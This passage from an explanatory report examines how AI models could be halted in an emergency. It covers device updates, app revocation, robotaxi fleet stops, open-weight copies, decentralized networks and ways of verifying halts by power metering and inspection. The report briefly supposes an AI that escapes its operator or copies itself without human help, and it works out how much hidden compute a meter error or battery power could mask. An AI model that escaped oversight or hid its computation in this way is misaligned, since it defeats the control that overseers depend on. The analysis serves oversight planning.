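A device that stays offline can escape all four measures, but a model on it can affect little beyond the device's owner and any equipment it controls. The vendor should leave the order in force indefinitely so that the device receives it when it reconnects.

A server-side setting is usually the fastest measure because the device has to download very little. Chrome already has code that deletes its built-in model, Gemini Nano. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), this happens if an employer's policy disables the feature, or if the user has gone 30 days without meeting the conditions for having it. The deletion can happen in the middle of a task. Google doesn't describe an emergency command to delete the model from every browser.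 To keep the model off devices, Google would also have to withdraw the file from its download servers, because otherwise the next web application to call one of Chrome's AI functions would start a new download.

Revoking the certificate that identifies an app's maker stops the app from opening, because the operating system checks that the certificate is still valid. In 2019, Apple revoked the certificate for Facebook's internal iPhone apps because Facebook had also used it to distribute a data-collecting app to the public. Employees could no longer open any app signed with that certificate, including those for food and transportation, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019).

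Revocation can take much longer to reach some phones. For these internal apps, Apple says a phone stores the result of a certificate check for three to seven days. The phone doesn't check again until that time has passed and someone has restarted it, so an app could keep working for weeks on a phone that nobody restarts. These apps also need a profile that expires after 12 months. Like the expiry of a chip license, its expiry should stop the app even on an offline phone.

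Revoking an app's certificate does not affect a model that runs elsewhere. OpenAI set May 8, 2026 as the date for revoking the certificate for its older Mac apps, after malicious code ran in the system that signed them. It gave users about four weeks to update because revoking the certificate immediately could have disrupted their work, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). Macs later refused to open old copies of ChatGPT and moved them to the trash with a malware warning, according to Heise's *Alleged malware*. Users could still reach the same models through newer apps or the web.

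Android phones run a daily scan that can automatically remove the most harmful apps. It disables less harmful apps without removing them, and the owner can turn them back on, according to Google's *On-device protections*.

A model that is part of the operating system has no separate app to revoke, so removing it would probably require an update. Microsoft already replaces its Phi Silica model automatically through Windows Update, but only on computers that have the latest general update, according to Microsoft's *KB5079265* (2026). Windows Update could presumably also deliver a version without the weights. Replacing a dangerous model with a safer one would be slower than deleting it. Chrome, for example, keeps using the old model until the new one has fully downloaded.

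Owners may resist an update that makes their device worse. In January 2025, Google released an update for its Pixel 4a phone that reduced battery life on some units to make the battery more stable. Google says the phone downloads the update automatically when charged and online. Some owners still avoided it until July, when Google appears to have closed the loophole they were using, according to Android Authority's *Google just forced some Pixel 4a holdouts* (2025).

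### The recall of the Galaxy Note 7

Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7, a phone whose battery could catch fire. When the official US recall began on September 15, 2016, Samsung had received 92 US reports of overheating, including 26 of burns, according to *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Owners could exchange the phone or get a refund. By September 27, Samsung had recovered 60 percent of the recalled phones in South Korea and the United States, according to Fortune's *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016). Some of the replacements overheated too, and on October 13 the US recall grew from 1 million phones to about 1.9 million, according to CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016).

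Samsung then made the remaining phones less and less useful. By early November, about 85 percent of the US phones had been returned and roughly 285,000 had not (Salvatore F., 2016, *Samsung says about 85 percent of Note 7s have been returned*). An update limited charging to 60 percent and showed a recall message each time the owner turned on the screen. By December 9, more than 93 percent had been returned, leaving at most about 133,000 phones. Samsung (2016) announced that a further update would stop those phones from charging or working as mobile devices. It planned to distribute the update within 30 days, starting on December 19.

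The carriers had to deliver this update, and Verizon, the largest in the United States, at first refused because it didn't want customers to be unable to call their families or emergency services during the holidays (Infopackets, *Samsung Note 7 to be Disabled Remotely*). Within a week it agreed to deliver the update (Pressman, 2016, *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones*), but held it back until January 5 (Verizon, 2016). The other large carriers chose dates from December 27 to January 8 (Android Authority).

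Even then, some owners seemed to have avoided the update, Fortune (2017) reported in January. Verizon said thousands of its customers were still using the phone, and it planned to redirect their calls (PhoneArena, *Verizon claims “thousands” of its customers still use the Note 7*). Carriers in New Zealand had agreed to cut off service to the phones entirely. This works even if an owner has blocked the update, but the phone can still be used on Wi-Fi.

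The recall took 12 weeks to pass 93 percent, but removing an AI model could go much faster because owners wouldn't have to send anything back. The final update is a closer comparison. It took a month to get from Samsung's announcement to the last large carrier's planned date, mostly because of the carriers' schedules. An update that deleted a model but left the phone able to make calls would also avoid Verizon's objection. But Note 7 owners had a refund and a fire risk as reasons to cooperate, while owners of a phone with a dangerous AI model might see no danger to themselves.

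An update that removes a model from most devices can still leave many copies. If it reached 93 percent of the 140 million Android devices with Gemini Nano, 9.8 million would still have the model. At 99.5 percent, 700,000 would.

### Machines that have to stop safely

A phone can stop in the middle of a task without hurting anyone, but a moving car has to reach a safe state first, usually by parking out of traffic. A two-legged robot may fall if its motors lose power, and a robot arm may drop what it is holding. These machines therefore need to come to rest in a safe position before the model shuts down. If people no longer trust the model to do this, a simpler, separate program has to do it instead, and the manufacturer must have installed that program beforehand.

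On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. Some stopped on elevated highways (EVMagz). The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic (GDN Online). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers were stranded for hours and that videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind. Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure. As far as is known, nobody had ordered these cars to stop, but an order to shut down the driving software immediately could have much the same result.

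Waymo, which operated about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, had to bring its fleet in during a power outage on December 20, 2025. The outage knocked out traffic lights and cellular networks. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send the company's remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited too long for a reply and added to the congestion.

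Waymo then told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to a company statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025). Tow truck operators still spent hours removing cars before service resumed on Sunday afternoon, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency vehicles in a disaster. California's utilities regulator said it was looking into the incident, according to Republic World (2025).

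A fleet-wide halt could create a similar queue. If 1,000 cars all needed help to park, and 50 remote workers each took one minute per car, the last car would wait 20 minutes. Cars that can park themselves avoid this delay, but they need a rule for what to do when they lose contact with the company. If they park whenever the connection fails, a network outage can take the whole fleet off the road, but if they keep driving, they may never receive an order to stop.

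### How much a halt on devices would matter

In most emergencies involving an advanced AI, shutting down the copies on phones and laptops could wait. Chou and Chang's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (2026) lists examples of what Google's new phone models can do, including checking whether a comment breaks a forum's rules and working out when to send a reminder. Google planned to add tool use during the preview, which would let these models do more than produce text. Even so, models this small are far less capable than the ones in data centers, which is why Apple handles its most demanding tasks on servers. Deleting the small models would also remove a safeguard, since Chrome uses Gemini Nano to detect scams.

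Halting a model on a device is more urgent when the model controls a vehicle or robot, because even a fairly simple model can then injure someone. It could also become urgent if a fault appeared in millions of identical copies at once.

Local models may also become more capable as personal hardware improves. Microsoft has announced a small developer workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run models with more than 120 billion parameters, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). A model with 120 billion parameters is about 36 times the size of Phi Silica at its launch, though Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 13 of these workstations. The workstation's owner chooses which models to install, so an update that removed Phi Silica would normally leave the others in place.

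## Copies of open-weight models

A phone maker can send out an update that deletes a model it installed, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't, because people download the weights as a file and run them with software made by others. The file has no expiry date and works on a computer that never goes online. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

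### Withdrawing a published model

A developer who regrets a release can delete the weights from the download site, but this doesn't affect copies on people's drives or on other sites, and anyone with a copy can publish it again. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew the language model WizardLM-2 within about a day of releasing it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights, and some reposted them.

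To catch reposted copies, a download site could compute a short fingerprint of a file and block any upload that matches, but changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. Users also often alter these files for ordinary reasons, such as fine-tuning a model or converting it to GGUF, a format that suits home computers. Hugging Face counted 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The Qwen team had published only 54 of them, so 28,477 would remain if it withdrew its own.

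Withdrawal is most useful soon after a release, when few people have the weights. It also interrupts automated systems that download the weights again each time they start a new machine.

Open models are easier to halt when companies host them for paying customers. The large cloud companies all offer open-weight models alongside closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They could withdraw an open model much as they withdrew Fable 5, which might end a large part of the open model's use within hours. But a customer who still wanted the model could rent bare machines and load the weights.

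### What the download counts mean

Alibaba said in August 2026 that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion for the year so far, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin*. That count leaves out downloads from other sites, including ModelScope, a large one run by Alibaba. Google's open models had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million.

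These figures don't show how many copies exist. One user may download the same model hundreds of times, while a company may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. Very small models, with fewer than 1 billion parameters, account for 83 percent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, as The AI Wire reports, and no model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded.

Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) is a better guide to the spread of large new models. It covers 15 notable models released between mid-June and mid-July, ranging from about half a billion to 952 billion parameters. Together they had 4.3 million downloads in 30 days from their original pages alone. If even one download in 10,000 were kept on a drive, a recall would have to reach 430 copies.

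Most of these copies come from developers outside the reach of US law. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese open models over 400 million more times than American ones, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). An order under a law like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act could apply to American companies that host a Chinese model, but probably not to its developer. The Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to TNW. Such limits could reduce future releases but would not remove copies already abroad.

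### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured this gap on an index that combines many tests. Their research group, Epoch AI, had found a three-month gap in October 2025. The current gap is probably larger than four months, because companies also have closed models they haven't released.

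Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, where much of the concern about dangerous AI lies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. A British government institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, which they can't do with a closed model on its developer's servers.

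These gaps limit what authorities gain by halting a closed model. The halt could solve the problem if the danger comes from a fault in the model's training, because other models may not share that fault. But if the model is dangerous because it is so capable, an open model with similar abilities may appear within about half a year, and nobody will be able to halt every copy of it.

### The memory needed to run a copy

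The memory needed to load a model is roughly

number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that holds the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | One 24 GB consumer graphics card |
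| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-center chip |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Seven 80 GB data-center chips |

A model also needs working memory to keep track of the text it is processing. Seven 80-gigabyte chips hold 560 gigabytes, so a trillion-parameter model would leave only 60 gigabytes for this. Servers usually come with eight such chips, which would leave 140 gigabytes.

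Real installations need more memory than the model itself takes up. Kimi K3's 1,561 gigabytes would fit on 20 Nvidia H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, but Hyperstack used 32. Those have 2,560 gigabytes in total, which left about 1,000 for working memory and other overhead.

The minimum could also fall. Hugging Face lists a 27-billion-parameter model that takes up only 3.9 gigabytes, or about 1.2 bits per parameter, and runs on a laptop. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would need about 144 gigabytes, or two data-center chips. Compression this heavy can damage a model, so it may not work as well for the largest ones.

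Someone without enough chip memory to hold a large model can still run it, though much more slowly, by keeping part of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory or on its drive and loading them as needed.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers of small models may tune them to do well on particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Even so, authorities who rely on controlling data centers may have only a year or two before a given level of ability reaches home computers.

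### Who owns the computing power

A few people with gaming cards can't do everything with a model that a company with a data center can. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't let most people use its abilities on a large scale, because running many copies takes specialized chips they can't afford. Most of these chips are in large clusters, where authorities can intervene.

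Ownership figures support this view. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Smaller cloud companies, AI developers and others owned the remaining quarter or so.

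Epoch AI counts rented chips under the company that owns them, which is useful for planning a halt because the owner can switch them off. A count by user would look very different. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an agreement among those developers alone would probably leave at least half of it running.

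An agreement among the five big owners would cover much more but still leave a lot. If 5 million H100s are a quarter of the total, the total is about 20 million, and the other owners' 29 percent is about 5.8 million. At 32 chips per copy, that would be enough for

5,800,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 181,000

copies of Kimi K3. This is only a rough figure, because Epoch AI converts chips by computing speed rather than memory, and most of them are busy with other work. But it shows that even a halt by all five companies would leave far more hardware than an open model needs to survive.

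Controlling data centers can therefore keep an open model from running in huge numbers, but it can't reliably reduce the number of copies to zero. Running 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 would take 32,000 chips, which would cost about $1.5 million a day to rent at Hyperstack's price. Few customers rent on that scale, but the rental for a single copy looks like any other small one.

A model with 30 billion parameters could keep running on gaming cards in home computers even if every data center in the world stopped. Epoch AI leaves these cards out of its ownership figures.

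### The case for halting AI through its chips

The researchers who have written most about a worldwide halt work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page by MIRI authors on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a halt is feasible because advanced AI depends on so few chips, factories and buildings. Only a handful of companies can make the chips, and a single Dutch company makes one of the machines they need. Training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips, which use as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can spot data centers of this size, and inspectors could easily recognize them from the inside.

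MIRI's argument is strong for stopping anyone from training a more capable model. It is much weaker for halting a model that is already public, because nobody needs to train it again and running it takes far less hardware than training it, as MIRI acknowledges. MIRI warns that better algorithms will make smaller groups of chips dangerous, and that an AI able to do AI research could be easy to copy and might not need much hardware. It concludes that a halt becomes harder every month.

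An international limit on the number of chips would not cover all the hardware that can run open-weight models. If inspectors monitored every group of more than 16 H100s, they would cover the 32 that Hyperstack used for Kimi K3 but miss the eight that can run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. Any limit on data-center chips would also miss gaming cards.

Barnett and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, hope that governments could leave consumer computers alone unless advanced models had already spread or dangerous AI needed very little computing power. But they give controls on consumer hardware their lowest grade for readiness. Chip-level controls wouldn't help with the cards people already own. Barnett and colleagues also warn that regulating a dangerous AI after its release would be much more intrusive than preventing the release, and might not work.

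Preventing release is technically much easier. Barnett and colleagues give their highest readiness grade to limits on publishing the weights of high-risk models. They give their lowest to two ways of making publication safer, which are building models that run only on particular hardware and building models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

Some plans for a worldwide halt don't try to remove existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to safe current applications. Governments could then ignore most of the open models already on people's drives. This is sensible if those models are safe, but it doesn't help if people later discover that one is dangerous.

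### Networks without an operator

Open models could become harder to stop if many people pooled their computers to run them. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of spreading AI training across distant machines. In distributed training, one company directs several data centers, so it can still stop the work. In decentralized training, independent participants contribute chips and no central organization coordinates them.

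A decentralized project could use a peer-to-peer network, in which computers communicate directly and divide the work among themselves. If one computer drops out, the others reorganize and continue. A replacement gets its instructions from its neighbors. Kryś and colleagues argue that a true peer-to-peer network could train or run models with no obvious point where authorities could intervene. Developers of decentralized AI recognize this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

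In mid-2025, no training system was fully decentralized, according to Kryś and colleagues. Two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. By then, the best-known startups in the field had raised about $145 million.

The projects have grown since then. In March 2026, a project named Covenant released a model with 72 billion parameters, which independent participants had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). A standard estimate of the work involved is six operations per parameter for each token:

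6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 12 times as many. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a closed model from 2025, is 5 × 10^26, about 1,000 times as many, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Decentralized training therefore worked in early 2026, but on a far smaller scale than training at the leading companies.

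Training over the internet is possible because the participants don't have to communicate constantly. In one Prime Intellect project, the participants combined their results only once every 38 minutes. But computers that run one copy of a large model together have to pass data along for every token it generates.

This makes a large model very slow on home computers. Kimi K3's weights would fill 66 consumer cards with 24 gigabytes each. Suppose the cards are in 66 different homes, and sending data from one to the next takes 50 milliseconds. Each token then takes at least

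66 × 0.05 s = 3.3 s

and an agent that has to write 10,000 tokens needs more than nine hours. On a data-center server that produces 100 tokens a second, the same work takes less than two minutes. The network could handle many requests at once, so its total output might still be useful, and engineers have ways to reduce the delay. But a single agent would remain slow. An early volunteer system called Petals, introduced in 2022, ran a model with 176 billion parameters on consumer cards at about one token a second.

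Kryś and colleagues mention Folding@home, a medical research project that uses the public's computers, as a precedent for the number of volunteers such a network might attract. At its peak, the project had 280,000 graphics processors. That many modern 24-gigabyte cards could hold about 4,200 slow copies of Kimi K3. They could instead hold 280,000 copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, one on each card, which would run at full speed because the cards wouldn't have to share the work.

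In the near future, separate copies of small models are more of a practical obstacle to a halt than peer-to-peer networks running large ones. The copies run on existing technology and don't depend on a network that authorities could disrupt. A peer-to-peer network relies on internet providers and on software that people have to download, and authorities could use both to shrink the network, even if they couldn't shut it down completely.

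### What happened to Conficker and Emotet

Attempts to remove botnets show how long unwanted software can survive on other people's computers. Conficker, a program that spread on its own between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of them, although Microsoft had already published a fix for the flaw it used. In early 2009, security companies and internet organizations began blocking the web addresses that infected computers checked for instructions, so the criminals behind it lost control of the computers.

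In 2015, researchers at Delft University of Technology reported that Conficker remained on nearly a million machines, six years after defenders had cut off the botnet. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. Many of the infected machines ran Windows XP, but infections declined more slowly than people replaced XP computers.

Police removed a later botnet, Emotet, much more thoroughly. It had infected more than 1.6 million computers, according to the US Justice Department. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers that controlled it. Police then used the botnet's own update system to send the infected computers a new version, which deleted itself on April 25. But the operators started Emotet again in November 2021, with help from another botnet that was already on many computers.

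An open-weight model would be harder to remove than either botnet. Conficker did little without instructions from its controllers, while a model will work for anyone who has the file. Emotet had an update system that police could take over, but open weights have no such system. Most owners of infected computers would have wanted the infection gone, but people download a model because they want it. They are also likely to copy it to their next computer, so it won't disappear as old machines wear out.

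A large model's hardware needs make it easier to contain than a botnet program, which can run unnoticed on almost any computer. A copy of Kimi K3 needs a group of expensive chips and slows down or displaces other work on them, so the owner of those chips has a good chance of noticing an unwanted copy. The same would be true if a capable large model one day spread copies of itself without human help.

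### RAND's last resorts

If a dangerous AI had spread around the world and nobody could list its copies, governments might consider measures that affect every computer at once. Vermeer, of RAND, examined three such measures in November 2025, choosing ones that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He assumed an extreme case, in which the AI could function without human help and threatened a catastrophe.

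The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which creates electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer considers the effect on computers highly uncertain, partly because buildings weaken the pulses, and large computing sites may be especially well protected. In his rough example, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate with their own nuclear weapons. The pulses might also damage power grids and communications enough to leave people less able to fight the AI.

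Shutting down the internet worldwide would not require weapons, but Vermeer doubts that the United States could do it alone, because it would have to control many companies and organizations at once, including many abroad. He considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in the time available because the internet has so many alternative routes. A partial shutdown would slow the AI's communication but also disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. The AI would still have to be removed, and people would have to organize its removal without the internet.

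The third option is to release specialized AI programs that occupy the computers the dangerous AI needs or find and delete its copies. This could do less damage than the other two options, but it is speculative. Vermeer warns that such programs could get out of control themselves and might not work against a sophisticated opponent.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing a crisis and plan together before one occurs. When authorities know which sites are running the AI, he prefers more limited action, such as cutting power to a group of data centers or a region. His skepticism seems justified, and open weights are another reason for it. The three options target computers that are running or connected, so a copy of the weights on an unplugged drive could survive all of them.

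## Confirming the halt, limiting the damage and restarting

After any of these measures, somebody has to confirm that the model has stopped, and the evidence they need depends on how much they trust the operator. An operator checking its own machines can mostly rely on its own records. A regulator may suspect that the operator is keeping a profitable copy running, and a foreign government may assume that the operator will falsify any evidence it controls.

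A check also covers only the machines that people know about, so it would have missed the checkpoint that OpenAI found late. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose locating the chips before checking what they are doing. Owners would report their chips to a registry, and inspectors would visit the declared data centers to look for a random sample of the reported chips.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | How far it depends on the operator |
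|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs | Which programs ended, when, and on which machines | Programs that never appeared in the logs; altered entries | Completely |
| Network traffic | Whether machines are still exchanging data with the outside | Work that stays inside the site; the content of encrypted traffic | Little, if the checker owns the sensors and knows every connection |
| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy, idle or off | Which model is running; small workloads; power from batteries behind the meter | Little with an outside meter, heavily with the chips' own readings |
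| Heat | Whether much equipment has been running in recent hours | A few busy servers; sudden changes | Little |
| Cameras | Whether anyone has moved or reconnected a machine | What a running machine is computing; rooms without a camera | Little, if the checker installed them |
| Inspection | Whether particular machines are unplugged | Undeclared sites; anything that happens after the inspectors leave | Inspectors need to be let in |

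Logs are the quickest evidence and good enough for most commercial halts, but a skeptical outsider can't rely on them. A chip's own power readings have the same weakness, because an operator can fake them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by putting a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the chip's power draw while it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI programs, and could identify the type of work from those recordings alone. Covering a whole site this way would take many probes.

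One meter for the whole site is more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether a site's power use reveals training. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same rate. The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator didn't try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Inference has no such steady rhythm because requests start and finish at different times, so to confirm that it has ended, a checker has to look at how much power the site is using.

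*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps, which monitor the data passing through a cable, as a separate source of evidence. Engineers would first have to design suitable taps or identify existing ones. A lack of network traffic would show only that the model isn't serving outside users.

### How far the power should fall

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model and 1.86 kilowatts when idle. If a site with 1,000 of these servers went from training on all of them to leaving them all idle, their power use would fall from 7.92 megawatts to 1.86, or by 77 percent. If the servers were off, only lighting, cooling and network equipment would still use power. The difference between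 idle and off matters because an idle chip may still hold a loaded model, which can answer the next request immediately.

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* that even intensive training used, on average, no more than 76 percent of the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts per server. A checker who relied on that rating would overestimate how much power use should fall after a halt, and might suspect a hidden workload that didn't exist.

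The meter's error determines how much work an operator could hide. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite an error of 5 percent for the chips' own power readings. If the site's meter were no better, the uncertainty with every server idle would be

0.05 × 1,860 kW = 93 kW

Each server that goes from idle to busy adds 6.06 kilowatts, so the error could hide

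93 ÷ 6.06 ≈ 15 servers

These 15 servers have 120 chips, enough for three copies of Kimi K3 at Hyperstack's figure of 32 chips per copy. With a meter accurate to 1 percent, only three servers could go unnoticed, and one copy needs four. Switching the servers off helps even more. If the remaining equipment used 200 kilowatts, a 5 percent error would be 10 kilowatts, enough to hide only one busy server.

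Inspectors can reduce the error by recording the meter's reading while they are in the building and can see that every server is idle. If the meter always reads a little high or low, comparing later readings with this baseline largely cancels the error. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar method for checking approved work, in which inspectors see the code once, record the chips' power draw and other measurements, and afterward check only that the measurements still match. More generally, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation is consistent with a given power record.

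Even a perfect meter at the grid connection would miss servers running on batteries or generators. Batteries that could power the whole site for five minutes hold 0.66 megawatt-hours, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3 for about 21 hours. Inspectors therefore need to monitor the batteries and generators too, or put the meter between them and the servers. They could also measure heat from the temperature and flow of the cooling water, since nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, whatever its source. But equipment takes time to cool, so warmth just after a halt doesn't show that chips are still running.

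Ordinary changes in demand can also look like a partial halt. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1-megawatt site serving users, where power rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. With 60 percent of its servers in use on average, the site drew 0.53 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A modest fall late in the evening could mean only that fewer people were using the service. A full halt would still be obvious, because the site would draw only about 0.12 megawatts with every server idle.

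### Checking machines in person

Inspectors who check only a sample of servers can easily miss a small hidden copy. If one copy of Kimi K3 is running on 4 of the 1,000 servers, and inspectors check 100 at random, they have about a 34 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to check about 530. They could save time by measuring the power going to each row of racks and starting with the rows that draw more than they should.

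Unplugging chips makes inspection much simpler. Scher and Thiergart consider unplugging an emergency measure feasible within a year. If a whole site loses both main and backup power, outsiders can check this from its power draw, what they know about its generators, and possibly thermal imaging, without seeing any of the operator's code.

A halt is harder to confirm at a site that mixes AI with other work. Staff can unplug only the AI chips, and cameras or inspectors can confirm it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of chips stacked on a table instead of in their racks, where they clearly can't be working. But the remaining work makes small AI workloads hard to detect from outside. If the other work draws 10 megawatts, a 5 percent error is 500 kilowatts, enough to hide 63 busy AI servers. Cutting off the whole site would be easier to verify but would also stop the other work, so Scher and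 Thiergart advise against putting important non-AI computing in the same data center as AI.

Checks have to continue after the first visit, because staff can plug a server back in within minutes. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the treaty's authority couldn't adequately verify, even if the chips were doing harmless work. Continuous checks, by on-site inspectors or another approved method, would then confirm that the chips stayed off.

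### What else stops

Halting one model stops every product that depends on it, in every country, but other models in the same buildings keep running. Cutting power to a building also stops its other tenants' systems, along with services elsewhere that depend on systems in the building. Cutting power to a whole region also takes down the backup copies that customers keep in neighboring buildings, and the sudden drop in electricity demand can disturb the grid.

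Customers who move to other regions may slow service there too. In the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues, the site failed to answer about 3 percent of requests in time at 60 percent average utilization. When incoming requests rose by about half, that share rose to about 15 percent. A region that took on that much extra traffic during a halt could also fail to answer more of its own customers' requests in time.

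Feldgoise and colleagues argue that how much to cut off should depend on the kind of incident. A provider can block a malicious customer's address or account, while an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once.

The cost of a missed copy also matters. Suppose the model runs on 40 of the 1,000 servers. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping those 40 for a day idles chips worth $15,360, while stopping all 1,000 idles chips worth $384,000. If the narrow cut has a 10 percent chance of missing a copy and the broad cut has a 1 percent chance, the broad cut is worth the extra money when a missed copy would cause damage of more than

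($384,000 − $15,360) ÷ (0.10 − 0.01) ≈ $4.1 million

The true threshold is higher, because rent is only a small part of what customers lose when their work stops.

A broad stop can also be harder to defend in court, as the US government found after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. It ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, but a court blocked the order, objecting that officials had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the order with another to the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez. An order to halt every advanced model because one had failed could face the same objection.

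### Organizations that depend on hosted models

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, GitLab's requests to it failed for a time. A failed request is mostly an inconvenience in a coding product, but it would be more serious in a hospital that used a hosted model to decide which patients to see first, or in a bank that used one to approve payments.

Such organizations have already had sudden failures of other shared software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed procedures, and some banks' services stopped working. Many hospitals kept treating patients by using the paper forms they keep as a backup for electronic records. A hospital can do the same when an AI model stops, but only while it still has enough staff who know how to do the work without the model.

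McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organizations need a plan. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required European banks to keep a register of their contracts with technology providers, plan how to leave any provider that supports a critical function, and test their continuity plans at least once a year. These rules were written for technology failures in general, but a bank could use the register to find out which of its services would stop if a particular model were shut down.

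An organization's list of dependencies should name the model behind each service, the cloud it runs on and the fallback. It should also include models inside software bought from other companies, which are easy to overlook. The fallback must remain available under the same order. A second model from the same developer would work if the order covered only particular models, as in June 2026, but not if it covered all the developer's models. Running the same model in another building doesn't help if the order covers that model everywhere.

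### What chemical plants do

Perez explains that engineers at chemical plants and refineries decide the order of emergency shutdown steps in advance, because cutting the power suddenly can release pressure or toxic gas. Sensors start an automatic shutdown when a measurement crosses a set limit. In a common design, the plant also moves toward its safe state if the shutdown system loses power or its signal. Expiring chip licenses follow the same principle.

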